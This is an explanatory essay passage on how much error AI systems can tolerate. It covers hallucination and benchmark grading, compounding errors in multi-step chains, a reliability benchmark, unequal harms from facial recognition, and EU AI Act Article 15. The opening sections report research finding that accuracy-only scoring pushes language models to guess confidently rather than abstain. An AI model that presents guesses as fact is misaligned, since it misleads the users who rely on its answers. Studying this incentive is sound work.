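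Some ignorance is unavoidable, because certain facts follow no pattern that a model could learn. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear once in the data indicates how many are missing from it, an idea they credit to Turing. Rare examples posed a similar problem for Feldman's classifiers, which had to choose a label. OpenAI denies that hallucinations are inevitable, because a language model can output "I don't know" instead.

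### Does the grading cause the guessing?

In a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested whether accuracy scores discourage a simple remedy. Each of four leading models of the time answered 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice and judged whether its two answers to each question agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the scores in the paper.

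| | Right, without the check | Right, with it | Wrong, without the check | Wrong, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would not adopt it. But it removed many more wrong answers than right ones. For GPT-5, the check is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least about a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good. For Gemini 3 Pro, the threshold is about half.

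Kalai and colleagues don't think one penalty can suit every purpose. Inventing a meaning for an acronym does little harm, but inventing a capacity limit for a lift could be dangerous. They propose stating the scoring rule in each question, as some school examinations do, so that a model can adjust to it. Telling the models that abstaining would earn half a point clearly raised the scores of three of the four, even without the check. But under scoring equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they were still answering too often.

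They also report that, with the rule stated, the check improved scores even when there was no penalty. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because when nothing rewarded abstaining, they changed the method so that the model picked the better of its two answers, which naturally doesn't reduce accuracy much.

The experiment shows that accuracy scores penalise one remedy for hallucination. It can't show how often developers have rejected remedies for this reason, and OpenAI did release gpt-5-thinking-mini despite its lower accuracy on SimpleQA. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a stated rule also has a practical weakness, because people seldom tell a chatbot how sure it should be before answering.

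### When small errors compound

Errors in the invoices are easier to tolerate because each one affects only a single invoice. In a chain of automated steps, one mistake can spoil every later step. If each step has probability p of being right, errors are independent, and every step has to be right, a chain of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ.

| Steps | 97% right per step | 99% right per step | 99.9% right per step |
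|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 22% | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 5% | 37% | 90% |

An error rate of 1% would be excellent for most classifiers, but at that rate two in five of the 50-step chains fail. To finish 95% of them correctly, the system can make only about one error in a thousand steps.

Catching errors matters even more in a chain of steps than it did with the invoices. Suppose each step of a 50-step chain is wrong 3% of the time, but a test catches 95% of the mistakes and the system repeats the step until it passes. If each attempt is independent, the chain succeeds about 93% of the time, compared with 61% for a chain of the same length in which each step has a 1% chance of an undetected error. Software often has such tests, but a summary of a patient's history usually doesn't. Repeated attempts may not be independent either, because a model that misreads a note may well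 misread it the same way again.

Small error rates are dangerous in transport because vehicles make so many decisions. A car that makes ten braking decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour, so an error rate of one in a million would produce a mistake about every 28 hours of driving. Most of those mistakes might be harmless, because the car can correct itself a tenth of a second later. But a system that fails to recognise an obstacle may keep failing until the car hits it, causing harm that cannot be undone.

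In medicine, people often don't know the figures they need to calculate an expected cost. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a literature review, included 21 sources, only five of which directly examined hallucinations, the reliability of outputs or ways to reduce hallucination. The rest were reviews, conceptual papers and expert opinion. A hospital that relied on so little evidence might assume that its doctors would catch an error they would actually miss. This is the best argument against tolerating errors in such settings. Expected cost may be the right thing to compare, but a cautious limit on errors is better than a confident estimate that depends on a guess about how often doctors catch them.

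A strict limit on errors can also do harm if it keeps a useful system out of use. Suppose staff get the dose wrong in 3,000 of a million prescriptions and a model would get it wrong in 1,000. Rejecting the model because 1,000 errors are intolerable would lead to 2,000 more. The model has to be compared with whatever would happen without it, and the case for a strict limit is strongest when that alternative is already very safe.

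### Being right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) argues that ordinary tests measure the best a model can do and hide how reliably it does it. Its benchmark has 544 questions that are easy for most people, such as naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. Under the strictest measure, a model passes a family only if it answers all four variants correctly on each of four attempts.

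This is the opposite of pass@k, which requires only one success. The model that solves each of ten problems half the time had the better pass@10, but it has only about a 6% chance of solving any given problem four times in a row, while the model that always solves six of the ten is certain to do so on those six.

The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Given four tries, they could solve every question in every family at least once. When they had to be right every time, they passed 85.8% of the families on average, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between what a model could do at least once and what it did every time was 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

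If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all sixteen answers in a family right only 61% of the time. The leading models did much better, which suggests that their errors cluster on certain questions. The simple formula pⁿ can therefore underestimate the reliability of chains of steps that avoid those questions, but people whose work consists of such questions would see errors at more than the overall rate. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text. According to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31% of wrong answers and miscounted objects another 23%.

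Kelly and colleagues deliberately built the exam around models' weak spots, keeping a seed question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four attempts. The figures therefore don't estimate how often a model fails on everyday questions. Rojas warns that a model that is right 96% to 98% of the time on one try can still fail most tasks with many steps. By the formula, failure becomes more likely than success at 17 steps for a model that is right 96% of the time and at 35 steps for one that is right 98% of the time, provided the steps are as tricky as these questions and nothing corrects a mistake along the way.

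### Why people forgive some errors

People already accept frequent errors from some systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists whom Willison (2024) quotes, give targeted advertising, fraud detection and weather forecasting as examples. In these fields nobody expects perfect accuracy, and a system is useful if it beats the existing methods. They add that we tolerate a lot of error even in medical diagnosis. But people expect AI in a consumer product to behave like software, which should do the same correct thing every time.

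An error does less harm when people expect it. Someone who hears that there is a 70% chance of rain knows the forecast may be wrong and can carry an umbrella, whereas someone who adds numbers on an ordinary calculator doesn't check the answer. If people treat a language model like the calculator, they stop looking for its errors and miss ones they could have caught. A developer can therefore affect how much harm an error does without changing the model, for instance by showing which parts of an answer are uncertain.

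The examples also differ in who is harmed by an error. An advertiser that shows someone the wrong advertisement mostly wastes its own money. A fraud detector saves the bank money on average, but when it blocks a legitimate payment, it can leave a customer unable to pay for a hotel room.

### Who pays for a mistake

Expected cost adds up losses regardless of who bears them. In the prescription example, suppose staff would have given the right dose to 800 of the 1,000 patients for whom the model gets it wrong. Switching to the model then spares 2,800 patients an error but causes one for 800 others. Most people would probably accept that exchange, but the total of 2,000 fewer errors does not show that some patients are worse off.

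An average can also hide the fact that one group suffers most of the errors. Suppose 100,000 people walk past police cameras and a facial recognition system wrongly matches 100 of them, or 0.1%, to a list of suspects. If a tenth of the passers-by belong to a group with a false match rate of 0.55%, against 0.05% for everyone else, 55 of the 100 come from that group. Each member is eleven times as likely as anyone else to be stopped by mistake. The police choose the system but bear little of this harm.

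Pasquinelli, in *How a Machine Learns and Fails*, argues that developers have many techniques for correcting errors but rarely discuss how those errors affect society. Models often cannot handle people who differ from the bulk of the training data, such as users with Scottish accents who talk to a voice assistant. Pasquinelli calls the overall effect normalisation, in which the average replaces the unusual.

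Pasquinelli also says that there is no scientific method for evaluating a model, and that training stops when a person decides that the error rate on a test set is acceptable. The first claim goes too far, because a fresh test set measures the error rate, within a known margin, for data from the same source. But statistical methods can't determine what rate is acceptable, or to whom, and Pasquinelli is right that somebody has to make that choice.

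### Error as something to optimise

Claudia Aradau and Tobias Blanke, who study the politics of technology, think that machine learning has changed what it means to object to an error. In *Algorithmic Surveillance and the Political Life of Error* (2021), they compare nineteenth-century disputes about identifying people by their bodies with recent disputes about facial recognition. They argue that machine learning optimises error rather than trying to eliminate it, and that facial recognition has therefore kept spreading despite many reports of its mistakes.

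A face recognition system can score how closely a face resembles a photograph on a list of suspects, and the police choose the score that triggers an alert. Raising this threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more suspects. Because the police can adjust this trade-off, a report of too many false alerts looks like a reason to raise the threshold, or to retrain the system on the faces it got wrong, rather than to stop using it.

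TU Delft's *The political dimension of algorithmic error* (2023) draws a similar conclusion from work by the historian Théo Lepage-Richer. Facial recognition errors have led to people being detained, and the usual response is to try to fix the algorithm. But developers can use mistakes to improve a machine learning system, so a protest based only on mistakes can end up helping them. In the essay's example, an art project called *Choreographic Camouflage*, dancers move unpredictably to confuse software that recognises people by the way they walk, but recordings of their movements would be excellent training data.

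Campolo observes in *Why We Should Take Errors Seriously in the Age of AI* that error rates now also mark the boundary between what people and models can do, as developers compare the two on one task after another. These comparisons do not address whether anyone should be doing the tasks.

This criticism also applies to choosing a system by expected cost, which is itself a way of optimising error. The criticism can be answered only if the comparison includes the option of having no system and counts the harm done by correct outputs. Someone who doesn't want the police to follow people through a city has more reason to oppose facial recognition as it gets more accurate. Fixing errors still helps people whom the police would otherwise have detained by mistake, whatever one thinks of the cameras.

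### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

European law leaves part of this judgement to developers. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must also perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifetime. Because the article lists accuracy and robustness separately, a good test score alone would not satisfy it.

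The company that provides a system must state the system's accuracy, and the measures used, in the instructions for use. The system must also be robust, meaning as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within it or in its surroundings, particularly when it interacts with people or other systems. The article suggests redundancy as one way to achieve this, including backups and plans for failing safely. Von Neumann's machines and Sussman's aircraft would fit that description. A backup copy of the same model would protect a hospital if a server broke, but it would repeat any shortcut the original had learned.

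Article 15 also covers systems that keep learning after release. Providers must limit the risk that biased outputs feed into later training, as could happen if a lender's model learned only from applicants it had approved. The cybersecurity requirements include protection against people who tamper with training data or alter inputs to fool the model.

The article sets no maximum error rate and no threshold at which a drop in performance counts as a failure of robustness, so someone still has to choose the tolerance. It also gives no rule for weighing a false alarm against a missed case. Article 13, on transparency, helps to show who bears the errors, since it requires a system's instructions to describe, where appropriate, its performance for the specific groups of people on whom it will be used.

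Technical standards are supposed to supply more detail, and a system that follows the officially recognised ones is presumed to comply with the requirements they cover. The European standards bodies fell behind schedule in writing these standards. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the rules were to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and a year later to systems in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission, citing the missing standards, proposed postponing the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest.
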